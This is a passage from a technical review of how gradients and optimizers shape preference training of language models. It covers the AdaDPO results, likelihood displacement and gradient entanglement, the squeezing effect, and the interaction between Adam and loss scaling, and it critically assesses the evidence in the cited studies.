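The softmax example refutes the inference from the ratio, but it doesn't describe full training. A real response has many tokens, each with its own softmax, and all of them depend on the same weights, so a step that lowers the probability of one response can lower the probability of a similar one too. Optimizers such as Adam also rescale the gradient before applying it.

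The log-probabilities of rejected responses may still change more in practice. Yan and colleagues trained two Baichuan2 models, with 13 and 33 billion parameters, each on four mixtures of the models' own responses and responses from elsewhere. In seven of the eight runs, the average log-probability per token moved further for rejected responses than for preferred ones. In one of these runs, with the larger model, it fell by 0.31 for rejected responses and rose by 0.002 for preferred ones. In the eighth run, it rose by 0.16 for preferred responses and fell by 0.07 for rejected ones.

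The derivatives with respect to log-probability are equal, so their ratio can't explain these differences. The differences must come from how log-probabilities depend on the weights. They may arise because the model is more confident about one response's tokens. When a token's probability is already near 1, its log-probability barely changes with the logits, whereas the log-probability of an unlikely token changes a lot. In their appendix, Yan and colleagues find that the two responses' gradients with respect to the token logits are similar in scale. They argue that the imbalance still matters once they consider the effects of generating a whole sequence, but they don't derive those effects.

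### What AdaDPO's results support

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 60,000 preference pairs, using four learning rates and four values of beta for each method. The DPO baseline was therefore tuned over as many settings as AdaDPO, 16 each. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 queries, the study reported both the raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers.

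| Result | DPO | AdaDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Best length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | 46.4% | 48.3% |
| Best raw win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Win rate, Arena-Hard | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| Score out of 10, MT-Bench | 8.01 | 8.03 |

AdaDPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in 13 of the 16 settings and the higher raw win rate in 9, which is close to an even split. If the settings were independent coin tosses, 13 or more wins would happen about 1% of the time. But the settings share the same data, starting model and test queries, and each method was run only once per setting, so the evidence is weaker than that. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult technical queries, shows no clear difference.

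The results are decent evidence of a small gain in length-controlled win rate for this model and dataset, but much weaker evidence that balanced gradients caused it, because the version of AdaDPO in these experiments doesn't equalize the derivatives. It computes the balancing factor from average log-probabilities per token and caps it at 2. One whole response can easily be e^50 times as likely as another, and exact balance would then require multiplying the more likely response's coefficient by e^50.

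Raising the cap lets the weights follow the balancing rule more closely, but it worsened the results. With beta at 0.01, the length-controlled win rate was 44.2% at a cap of 2, 40.5% at 2.5, 38.4% at 5 and 34.9% at 10. Chen and colleagues plausibly attribute the decline at high caps to unstable training. They also call performance robust between 1.5 and 2.5, although the drop from 2 to 2.5 is about twice AdaDPO's best-case lead over DPO.

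They also tried two balancing rules, one for plain probabilities and one for probabilities relative to the reference model. These generally require different weights, so satisfying one rule usually breaks the other. Both rules performed essentially the same. That would be surprising if the benefit came from balance in a particular variable, but less so if it came from something both rules do, such as giving preferred responses more weight as training separates the pair.

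Chen and colleagues also report that their method produced shorter responses than DPO in 12 of the 16 settings, and they take this as direct evidence that DPO's gradient asymmetry encourages long answers. But their per-token averaging changes how length affects the weights, so it could have shortened the responses by itself.

### The missing control

A useful control is DPO with a constant extra weight on preferred responses. An experimenter would record the average ratio of the two coefficients during an AdaDPO run, then use that number for every pair throughout training. If the gain remained, it would come from the extra weight rather than from adjusting that weight for each pair. Chen and colleagues mention a constant factor that would tilt their rule toward either response, but report results only for a factor of 1.

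Ma and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of extra weight from that of balance. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on safety data with two simple reweighting schemes. One only ever increased the preferred response's weight. The other could also reduce it when the rejected response was likelier, as balance requires. The first scored 77.7%, the second 67.6%, and DPO 68.2%. These results fit the simpler explanation that extra weight on preferred responses helps. They don't clearly refute balance, because Ma and colleagues say the second scheme trained unstably, and it did best in their small synthetic experiment.

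Many other variants change that weighting along with something else. *SGDPO* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from Feng and colleagues' ratio and reports relative gains of up to 9.19% over DPO's scores. It enlarges the preferred response's derivative by comparing whole responses with randomly chosen parts of others, which also adds randomness and two settings to tune. *BPO* (2025) trains only on the preferred response when its reward has risen too little relative to the rejected one's fall. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) scales down the rejected response's gradient.

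A few experiments use constant weights, though none in AdaDPO's setup. In *DPO-Shift* (2025), Yang, Jiang and colleagues multiplied the rejected response's term by a fixed number between 0.5 and 0.95, so the preferred response had up to twice the weight of the rejected one. On Llama 3-8B, a multiplier of 0.9 raised the MT-Bench score from DPO's 6.51 to 6.74, but 0.5 lowered it to 6.12. On Qwen 2-7B, no fixed multiplier beat DPO. Yan and colleagues used fixed weights in a ratio of 1.25 to 1, which improved mathematics results by a point or less.

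Xu and colleagues found larger effects on accuracy. When they trained Mistral-7B with the rejected term multiplied by 0.25, 0.75 and 1, accuracy was 98%, 88% and 83%. On their main model, accuracy stalled at 66% when they removed the term entirely. A constant weight can therefore affect accuracy a great deal without any pair-by-pair balancing. But its effect varies so much between models that only a run in AdaDPO's own setup could show how much of the 1.9-point gain it accounts for.

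## How the gradients of preferred and rejected responses interact

During DPO, the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses sometimes both fall. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses *likelihood displacement* when the loss falls at the same time. The leading explanation comes from the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the weights. This explanation is the strongest case for a gradient diagnostic in preference training, because a short derivation gives predictions that several groups have tested by changing the data or the loss. It is also stated in terms of the weights, which are what training actually changes, so it avoids the choice of variable that undermined the ratio argument behind AdaDPO.

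### One training step

Let g_w be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability with respect to the weights, and g_l the gradient of the rejected response's. The gradient of the DPO loss is −c(g_w − g_l), where c = β·σ(−β·m) is positive. With learning rate η, one SGD step on a single pair changes the weights by

Δθ = ηc(g_w − g_l)

For a small step, the change in any quantity is approximately the dot product of its gradient with Δθ. A dot product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results, so the dot product of a vector with itself is its squared length. The log-probabilities and the margin therefore change by about

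- preferred: ηc(|g_w|² − g_w·g_l)
- rejected: ηc(g_w·g_l − |g_l|²)
- margin: ηc|g_w − g_l|²

The change in the margin is never negative, but the preferred log-probability rises only if g_w·g_l is smaller than |g_w|². Any loss that depends only on the margin, and falls as the margin grows, gives the same formulas with a different c. The table shows three examples, with changes in units of ηc.

| Squared length of g_w | Squared length of g_l | g_w·g_l | Preferred | Rejected | Margin |
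|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 | +7 |

In the first row, a training log would show a growing margin and a falling loss while both responses became less likely.

For a single pair, displacement requires g_l to be longer than g_w and to point in a similar direction. Overlap alone is not enough. The dot product of the two gradients can't exceed the product of their lengths, so the preferred log-probability cannot fall if they are equally long. A response's gradient tends to be longer when the response has more tokens, or when the model assigns those tokens low probability.

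### What makes the gradients overlap

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) derived these conditions in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* and named the effect *gradient entanglement*. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on pairs of summaries with DPO and a range of similar methods. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses tended to fall. Under methods whose loss includes an extra term for the preferred response, its log-probability rose. Both results fit the conditions, but the second would be expected under almost any theory, since the extra term rewards the preferred response.

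Their experiment with GPT-2, a small older model, is more informative. The prompts were short statements such as "1 week to my Birthday!", and the preferred response named the right sentiment. In one dataset, each response was just "Positive" or "Negative". In the second, both responses added "sentiment" after that label, and in the third they added "sentiment based on my judgement".

The preferred log-probability rose with the one-word responses, fell with the short ending and fell further with the long one. The cosine similarity of the gradients (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths) increased in the same order, from negative for the single words to positive for the short ending and higher for the long one. In a fourth dataset with shared words on both sides, the gradients for the contrasting words "positive" and "negative" had a negative dot product, while those for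 the shared words were much more alike, and some were almost parallel.

The shared words matter because DPO pushes the probability of "sentiment" up when it follows "Positive" and down when it follows "Negative". The two contexts are similar, so each push also affects the probability in the other context, and the stronger push determines the direction in both. If the model gives "sentiment" a lower probability after "Negative" than after "Positive", the downward push is stronger, and the word becomes less likely in both contexts. Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model, assuming the shared words are more likely after the preferred word than after the rejected one.

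However, they acknowledge that the preferred log-probability fell in both datasets with endings, even though the condition for it to rise was met in both. They suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. The gradients therefore put the three datasets in the right order but gave the wrong direction for two.

This supports a prediction about relative size. Because the experimenters deliberately changed the text, it also supports a causal claim about shared endings, at least for this small model. It doesn't establish that shared endings have their effect through the dot product, because a longer ending also makes both responses longer.

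### A similarity score from before training

Computing two gradients for every pair in a dataset is expensive, so Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper score. It uses hidden embeddings, the vectors from which a model computes the logits for each next token. Let H_w be the sum of these vectors over all the tokens of the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

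CHES = H_w·H_l − |H_w|²

This score is the first-order expression for the preferred response with its sign reversed and summed embeddings in place of gradients, so a higher score should mean a larger fall. The derivation treats the embeddings as if training could adjust each one freely, and it sets a large group of coefficients to one. On average, over 69% of those coefficients are positive, so the score is a rough approximation of the full expression. Computing it takes only one pass through the data and no training.

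One test of the score used UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The pairs were ranked by score, and three models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters were each trained separately on 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking. In every model, the order of the groups by score exactly matched their order by displacement, meaning how far the log-probability of the preferred response fell. Five groups can fall into 120 different orders, so a match in all three models is very unlikely to be luck. The preferred log-probability fell severely for the highest-scoring pairs and rose for the lowest-scoring ones.

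Two other measures of similarity failed the same test: edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and the dot product of the responses' last hidden embeddings. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that several studies blame displacement on similar pairs but measure similarity differently. These two failures show that the choice of measure matters, so the claim that similar pairs cause displacement is too vague to test until someone specifies the measure.

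The CHES result is good evidence that the score predicts displacement, because the score is computed before training and the groups are compared afterward. Length is a possible confounder. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one, because nearly all dot products between hidden embeddings are positive, so each extra rejected token adds to the score. That fits the first-order account, in which a longer rejected response tends to have a larger gradient. But the difference in length might predict displacement nearly as well by itself, and it was not among the measures compared with CHES.

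### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Displacement is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good responses. Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse ones, and they found a case of this in safety training.

The experiment started with two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model generated two responses to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and a reward model chose between two responses with the same label. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals.

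They then trained each model with DPO for one pass over its own pairs. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Refusing was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain why the models became less safe.

Next, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores on a length-corrected version of CHES, and refusal rates rose. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Two quite different ways of countering displacement both protected refusals, which supports the claim that displacement caused the harm.

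Three details weaken the case that filtering worked by removing similar pairs:

- The full training set has about 370 pairs, or roughly a dozen batches of 32. The filtered set has about 18, which is less than one batch. Less training could explain why refusals did not fall, though not why they rose. Razin and colleagues report that refusals dropped again once they kept more than 15% of the pairs, but keeping more pairs also means more updates. A random sample of 18 pairs would have been a useful control.
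- Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have low scores, so the filter favored pairs that clearly show what to refuse. Pairs of two refusals carry little information about refusing, whatever their embeddings.
- Training on refusals and non-refusals that people had labeled also avoided displacement, but those runs used a learning rate one-fifth as high.

The experiment shows that the choice of training pairs causally affects whether the model becomes less safe. Displacement probably mediates this effect, but the experiment doesn't establish this. An experimenter could test it more directly by keeping only pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer, then comparing high- and low-scoring subsets of equal size.

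### Where the lost probability goes

The first-order formula covers the two responses in a pair, but not the other responses that gain probability when both of those lose it. Razin and colleagues studied this in the simplest case, training on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose sharply at first.

A model computes a token's logit as the dot product of the current hidden embedding and the token's own vector, called its unembedding. DPO moves the hidden embedding along the difference between the unembeddings of the preferred and rejected tokens. Suppose No is preferred to Never, and the vectors have two coordinates, roughly "negation" and "brevity", with No at (1, 1), Never at (2, 0) and Yes at (−1, 1). No minus Never is (−1, 1). Adding this difference to the hidden embedding leaves the logit of No unchanged, lowers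 that of Never by 2 and raises that of Yes by 2. The margin between No and Never grows as intended, but Yes gains the most because the difference points away from negation.

Yuan and colleagues prove that DPO always raises the probability of the preferred response when both responses have one token. This seems to contradict the example here, but their proof assumes that training changes only the output layer and leaves the hidden embedding fixed, which rules out the movement in the example. Fine-tuning usually changes both, so displacement remains possible with single tokens.

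The one-word experiments are less alarming than their headline numbers, and they are much weaker evidence of lasting harm than the refusal experiment. Razin and colleagues report that the probability of the preferred word fell by between 0.21 and 0.96, but each figure is the largest fall between any two steps of a run. Their appendix lists the words whose probability had risen most since the start. After 100 steps, these included the preferred word itself in four of the six combinations of model and word pair. In the other two, the probability had mostly gone to variants of the same word, such as "no" with a space before it. "Yes" had gained a lot after five steps but was no longer among the top gainers after 25.

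Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer a more general account of how training on one response affects others. They write the change in a response's log-probabilities after one step as −η·A·K·G, where the three factors are

- G, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits on the training example, which gives the direction and strength of the push;
- K, a matrix of dot products between logit gradients, which measures how far a push on the training example carries over to the response of interest;
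- A, a matrix that converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability, given the model's current probabilities.

DPO has one such product for the preferred response and another, with the opposite sign, for the rejected one. The formula is the same first-order expansion as before, but applies to any response. Extending it from one step to a whole run relies on the assumption that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable.

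They derive the *squeezing effect* from this. Suppose a model chooses among four tokens, and gradient descent only pushes down the least likely one. That token's logit falls, and each other token's logit rises in proportion to its own probability. The table gives the resulting changes per unit of step size.

| Probability before | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | +0.80 | +0.15 |
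| 0.15 | +0.15 | −0.50 |
| 0.04 | +0.04 | −0.61 |
| 0.01 (rejected) | −0.99 | −1.64 |

Only the most likely token gains probability. The two middle tokens lose probability even though nothing pushed them down directly, and a preferred response in that position could lose probability too.

DPO also pushes up the preferred token, which cancels the squeezing exactly if the preferred and rejected tokens follow the same text. This is why squeezing did not appear in the single-softmax example used against the ratio argument. Once two responses diverge, their later tokens follow different text, so the pushes cancel only partly. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that squeezing becomes more complicated in real models.

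They tested the account on models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the log-probability of every type of response they tracked fell, including rephrasings of the preferred responses. To find where the probability went, they tracked the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred response. The total log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. This confirms that probability became concentrated on the model's top choices, as squeezing implies, but other causes of growing confidence would produce the same rise.

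Their intervention addresses the cause more directly. Squeezing should be worst when the rejected response is already unlikely, so they made rejected responses more likely by fine-tuning the model on both preferred and rejected responses before running DPO. As they expected, other responses then lost probability more slowly. Before DPO, the modified model won 47% of comparisons with the standard one. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude. After six passes, its win rate with Claude as judge had fallen to 54%.

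These results support the claim that the extra fine-tuning caused the improvement, and give partial support to the claim that the squeezing effect plays a causal role. But the extra fine-tuning also trained the model on twice as many responses, which might have improved it for a different reason. A fair control would add the same number of good responses that don't resemble the rejected ones.

The squeezing and similarity accounts largely agree. An unlikely rejected response has a large gradient, which is one of the two requirements for displacement in the first-order formula, and fine-tuning on that response shrinks the gradient. The accounts differ in emphasis, however. Squeezing should be milder when the model itself generated the rejected response, because the model assigns that response a fairly high probability. But displacement was severe in the refusal experiment, which used the models'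 own responses, so similarity between the preferred and rejected responses probably matters more there.

A few tokens may account for much of the displacement. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of it to outlier tokens whose probability drops a lot. Most studies plot the log-probability of the whole response, which cannot show whether a few tokens dropped a lot or every token dropped a little.

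### The disentanglement band

If displacement depends on the balance between two gradients, a developer could prevent it by changing their weights. Let d_w and d_l be the coefficients that a loss places on g_w and g_l. In DPO they are equal. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, show that, when the cosine similarity ρ is positive, the preferred response does not fall and the rejected one does not rise as long as

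ρ·|g_l|/|g_w| ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ (1/ρ)·|g_l|/|g_w|

They call this range the *disentanglement band*. In the first worked example, the gradients have lengths 2 and 3 and a dot product of 5, so ρ is 5/6 and the band runs from 1.25 to 1.8. DPO's ratio of 1 is below the band, and both log-probabilities fall. With a ratio of 1.5, which is inside the band, the preferred log-probability would rise by 1 unit and the rejected one would fall by 1.5. The band narrows as the directions of the gradients become more similar, and it shrinks to a single point when they are parallel.

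The inequality is a rearrangement of the general condition that Yuan and colleagues published in 2024, so both studies give the same condition for displacement. The newer study adds an intervention, reward calibration, which continually adjusts d_w/d_l toward |g_l|/|g_w|, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. Yuan and colleagues had suggested the same ratio as a possible design.

On a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO often left the band and both log-probabilities fell. CPO, which adds a term for the preferred response, could err in the other direction, with both rising. With calibration, runs stayed inside the band more often, and the preferred response more often held steady while the rejected one declined. Changing the ratio therefore changes how the log-probabilities move. This is causal evidence, but the test is not demanding, because putting more weight on a response should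 generally make it more likely.

The evidence that this improves the finished model is mixed:

| Model and method | Benchmark average without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 |
| Mistral-7B, CPO | 35.86 | 36.25 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 44.80 | 45.28 |

DPO gained 12 points from calibration on Mistral-7B, but its uncalibrated run scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gives about 25%. Another uncalibrated method, DDRO, scored exactly the same as DPO on three of the six benchmarks. Both runs, or their evaluations, had probably broken down, so the gain is weak evidence about ordinary DPO. Where the uncalibrated run on Mistral-7B was sound, calibration changed the average by between −0.05 and +0.39 points. Chen, Wu and colleagues describe calibration as mainly a stabilizer for weak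 runs on that model.

The study's best DPO result came from the 2.8-billion-parameter model, whose calibrated version won about 70% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. Even there, it isn't clear that staying in the band produced the benefit. The rejected gradient is usually longer, so calibration tends to give preferred responses more weight overall, and the study lacks the same constant-weight control as AdaDPO's. The results therefore support the claim that calibration changes how the log-probabilities move, but not that this change improved the benchmark scores.

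### Limits of the first-order account

Papers use "displacement" for different patterns, which makes their curves hard to compare. Razin and colleagues' formal definition compares the probability of preferred responses at the end of training with their probability at the start. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes displacement as a tendency for the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses to go to zero. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, reports displacement in a DPO run where the implicit reward of preferred responses rose early and then declined to about +2, while that of rejected responses reached −25. Because the reward of preferred responses was still positive, they were more likely than under the reference model. If training started from that model, the run shows no displacement by the formal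 definition.

The formulas also assume one small step on one pair. The gradients change over a real step, which may be why the condition failed for the GPT-2 datasets with shared endings. In a batch of 32, each pair contributes only one thirty-second of the average gradient, and the other 31 pairs can affect its preferred response more than its own rejected response does. Razin and colleagues prove that other pairs can lower a preferred response's log-probability even when their responses have little in common with it.

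Measurements from one pair or a small batch are also noisy, so Chen, Wu and colleagues had to smooth their estimates with a running average. They measured gradient lengths only in the output layer or the last trainable adapter. They checked this shortcut on Mistral-7B, where it gave a band similar to the one from the full gradient.

Finally, the predictions from these dot products hold for plain SGD, but the rescaling in Adam and similar optimizers can reverse the predicted direction. Suppose a model has two weights, with g_w = (1, 2) and g_l = (4, 1). The SGD step is proportional to g_w − g_l, or (−3, 1). Since |g_w|² is 5 and g_w·g_l is 6, this step lowers the preferred log-probability by 1 unit. If the optimizer divides the first entry by 3 and leaves the second alone, the step becomes (−1, 1), and the preferred log-probability rises by 1 unit.

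Razin and colleagues trained with RMSProp, which rescales gradients much as AdamW does, and their score still ranked the groups correctly. This is encouraging for the score, but anyone who uses logged dot products to explain an AdamW run should first apply the optimizer's rescaling to them.

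## How the optimizer turns a gradient into a change of weights

SGD multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, so doubling every gradient doubles every step. But most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, and with either of these, a method can halve every gradient in a run and barely change the training. An explanation based on gradient size therefore has to take the optimizer into account.

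### The Adam update

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient entry g and one of g²:

u ← γ₁u + (1 − γ₁)g

v ← γ₂v + (1 − γ₂)g²

The decay rates γ₁ and γ₂ determine how slowly the averages forget old gradients. Common values are 0.9 for γ₁ and 0.95 to 0.999 for γ₂. (Most papers write them as β₁ and β₂, but they have nothing to do with DPO's beta.) Both averages start at zero, so at step t Adam divides them by 1 − γ₁ᵗ and 1 − γ₂ᵗ to correct for the low start. If û and v̂ are the corrected averages and η is the learning rate, the weight changes by

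−η·û / (√v̂ + ε)

The constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero.

Now multiply every gradient in the run by a positive constant c. This multiplies û by c and v̂ by c², so √v̂ also grows by a factor of c. The step becomes

−η·cû / (c√v̂ + ε) = −η·û / (√v̂ + ε/c)

The constant now appears only in ε/c. As long as that term is much smaller than √v̂, the step barely changes.

Suppose a model has two weights with gradients 0.3 and 0.003. At the first step, û equals g and v̂ equals g², so Adam moves each weight by the full learning rate in the direction opposite its gradient. The table gives the size of each weight's step.

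| Loss | Gradients | SGD, η = 0.1 | Adam, η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 and 0.003 | 0.03 and 0.0003 | 0.001 and 0.001 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 3 and 0.03 | 0.3 and 0.003 | 0.001 and 0.001 |

SGD moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second, while Adam moves them equally far.

The size of later steps depends on how consistent each weight's gradients have been. For equal decay rates, and leaving out ε and the correction for the start, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write the step in *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* as −η·sign(u)/√(1 + r), where r = (v − u²)/u². The numerator of r is the variance of the weight's recent gradients, so r is a ratio of noise to signal. A weight with a perfectly steady gradient has an r of 0 and moves by the full learning rate. If the recent gradients average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, r is 9 and the weight moves about a third as far.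 Multiplying all the gradients by c doesn't change the step, because c² cancels in r.

Even this measure of noise does not have to be precise. When Zhou and colleagues rounded a rescaled version of r to one of 16 values, models still trained about as well in pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### Scaling the loss in a real run

Xie, Boluki and colleagues (2026) tested the cancellation directly in *Ratio-Free Policy Optimization*. Their variant of GRPO multiplies all advantages by 2 divided by the number of responses per prompt, which is one-eighth with 16 responses. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with AdamW, once with this factor and once without, keeping every other logged setting the same.

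The median gradient norm was 0.0022 with the factor and 0.017 without it, a 7.6-fold difference, but the learning curves were almost the same. Both runs started at a score of 0.41 on a programming benchmark and averaged 0.664 and 0.655 over the last ten evaluations. One run per setting can't rule out a small effect, but an eightfold change in SGD's learning rate would normally have an obvious one. Someone who compared only the gradient norms could have concluded that the factor made training much gentler.

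### Where the cancellation fails

The constant ε matters when gradients are tiny, as they often are in large models. A gradient norm of 0.0022 spread over 4 billion weights gives a root-mean-square entry of only about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸. If Xie and colleagues used the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, it shortened the step of a weight with that typical gradient by about 22%, compared with about 4% in the run with larger gradients. The match between their runs therefore suggests both that AdamW cancels most of the eightfold factor and that moderate differences in step size did little harm.

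Norm clipping is another exception, because its threshold is fixed. Suppose the threshold is 1 and two successive batches have gradient norms of 0.5 and 4. Clipping reduces the second norm to 1, so the second gradient enters Adam's averages with twice the norm of the first. If the loss were ten times larger, clipping would reduce both norms to 1. The experiment on loss scaling hardly tests this, since both median norms were far below its clipping threshold of 1.

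Weight decay breaks Adam's invariance to loss scaling only in some versions of Adam. The older approach adds a multiple of each weight to its gradient, so scaling the loss changes the balance between fitting the data and shrinking the weights. AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step that doesn't involve the gradient, so scaling the loss doesn't change that balance. Xie and colleagues list this separate decay among the things that break the invariance, but the AdamW formula implies that it doesn't.

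The cancellation also requires a constant multiplier. If a steady gradient suddenly grows tenfold, with decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, the average u adjusts within a few dozen steps, but v takes thousands. The step therefore grows to about five times its usual size within 20 updates, then slowly shrinks back. This is why a spike in the gradient norm can disturb a run under Adam even though a consistently high norm does not.

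Finally, Adam cancels a multiplier on the loss but not one inside the model. LoRA multiplies the product of its two small matrices by a scaling factor before adding it to the frozen weights. Doubling that factor doubles the matrices' gradients, which Adam cancels, but also doubles the effect of each step on the model's weights. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) compared raising this factor with raising the learning rate, starting from the same settings, on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with AdamW. Raising the factor reached a lower loss than any learning rate did. The better run in such a comparison may well have larger gradients, but their size does not explain the lower loss.

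### The wrong measure of size

The usual gradient norm is closely tied to progress under SGD. For a small step, the loss falls by approximately minus the dot product of the gradient and the step. SGD's step is −ηg, so the loss falls by

η(g₁² + g₂² + …)

This is the learning rate times the squared norm. If each weight instead moves by η against the sign of its gradient, as in Adam's first step, the loss falls by

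η(|g₁| + |g₂| + …)

In the two-weight example, the second weight contributes 0.01% of the fall under SGD and 1% under the sign rule.

The difference is much larger in models with many weights. For example, one gradient with 10,000 entries might have a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere, while another has 0.01 in every entry. Both have norm 1, but their absolute entries sum to 1 and 100, so a sign-based update with the same learning rate lowers the loss 100 times as much for the second. With 4 billion weights, two gradients of equal norm can differ in this sum by a factor of up to about 63,000.

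The sum of absolute gradients is only an approximation for Adam, because noise gives some of the averages u the wrong sign and r shortens the steps of inconsistent weights. Recording the step the optimizer actually took and computing its dot product with the gradient avoids both problems and gives the correct first-order change in the loss under any optimizer.

### What Adam does not cancel

Adam receives only the combined gradient of a batch, so it can't undo how heavily the loss counts each example relative to the others. Suppose one example's gradient for some model weight is +1 and another's is −2. If the loss counts the two examples equally, the gradients sum to −1 and Adam's first step raises the weight. If the loss counts the first example ten times as much, the sum is +8 and the step lowers the weight.

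*Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this can matter in models that forecast series such as electricity use or sales. These models usually divide each series by a measure of its spread, b, before making a forecast. Many training programs then multiply the forecast by b before computing the loss. With a squared-error loss, this multiplies the series' gradient by b², so series with a large spread dominate.

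In one experiment, a small transformer was trained with SGD on three kinds of artificial series, with gradient weights of 1, 10 and 100. It learned the most heavily weighted kind about 50 times as fast as the least weighted. The gap disappeared when the loss was computed before multiplying by b, or when all the series had the same spread. The gap remained when every batch gradient was rescaled to length 1, because this multiplies the gradients of all the examples in a batch by the same factor.

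Under Adam, the gap shrank from about fiftyfold to tenfold. Adam gives relatively large steps to weights that receive only small gradients, which may have helped where different series depended on different weights. It can't help in this way where the series share a weight.

Stepka and colleagues also pre-trained four forecasting models with AdamW, using the same data and learning rate for both versions of the loss. Because AdamW cancels most of any overall difference in gradient size, this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the relative weights. Computing the loss before multiplying by b reduced the main error measure in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, and by an average of 18.8% on a broad forecasting benchmark.

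Alignment methods also weight some training examples more than others. DPO gives more weight to pairs with small margins, and GRPO changes each prompt's weight when it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Adam doesn't remove either kind of weighting, though they may not matter much. When Xie and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from their own method, the gradient norm became about 2.5 times as variable, but accuracy on a set of 100 math problems fell only from 0.91 to 0.89.

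### Why Adam beats SGD on transformers: the noise explanation

Adam usually trains transformers, the networks behind most language models, much better on text than SGD does. Attempts to explain this gap show what can happen when researchers test a diagnostic properly.

*Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (2019) proposed that gradient noise explains why Adam outperforms SGD on transformers. In image networks, the size of the sampling error in a batch gradient roughly follows a bell curve. In transformers trained on text, it is heavy-tailed, meaning that errors many times the usual size are much more common than under a bell curve. With SGD, one such error can move the weights far in a wrong direction, whereas Adam and clipping limit its effect. The noise was heavy-tailed where Adam outperformed SGD, and the proposed mechanism was plausible.

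Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, reproduced the heavy tails, then removed the sampling noise by increasing the batch size up to the whole dataset. If noise caused the gap between SGD and Adam, the gap should shrink as batches grow. They tested this on two image tasks and three language tasks, tuning the learning rate for each batch size and using three random seeds. The gap didn't shrink, and on the language tasks it grew. Larger batches also meant fewer steps, but the gap still grew when they compared runs after similar numbers of steps.

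The noise did have heavy tails, but the gap persists without them, so they can't be its main cause. Kunstner and colleagues leave open the possibility that heavy tails affect training with small batches. The theory is also unsettled, and *Can Adaptive Gradient Methods Converge under Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (2026) still describes the success of adaptive methods under such noise as largely unexplained.

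In the full-batch experiments, a much simpler rule than Adam closed most of the gap between Adam and SGD. The rule moves every weight by a fixed distance according to the sign of its gradient and adds momentum (a running accumulation of past steps). With small batches, the same rule could be worse than SGD. This suggests that rescaling each weight's step is central to Adam's advantage with large batches, but doesn't explain why transformers need this rescaling.

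### Rare words, batch sizes and learning rates

The next explanation concerned the data. A few words make up much of any text, while most words are rare. According to *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025), Kunstner and others found in 2024 that SGD learns rare words much more slowly than Adam does. In their experiments, the gap appeared when some classes were much rarer than others and vanished when the data were balanced.

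Later experiments showed that this imbalance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a large gap between Adam and SGD. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on human DNA, using five symbols that occur about equally often, except for the one that marks unread positions. SGD finished with about 11% higher loss than Adam. They then trained an image transformer on a dataset with many rare classes, where the 2024 work had found a clear gap. Changing some details of the network and clipping the gradients removed about 93% of that gap, even though the classes remained imbalanced.

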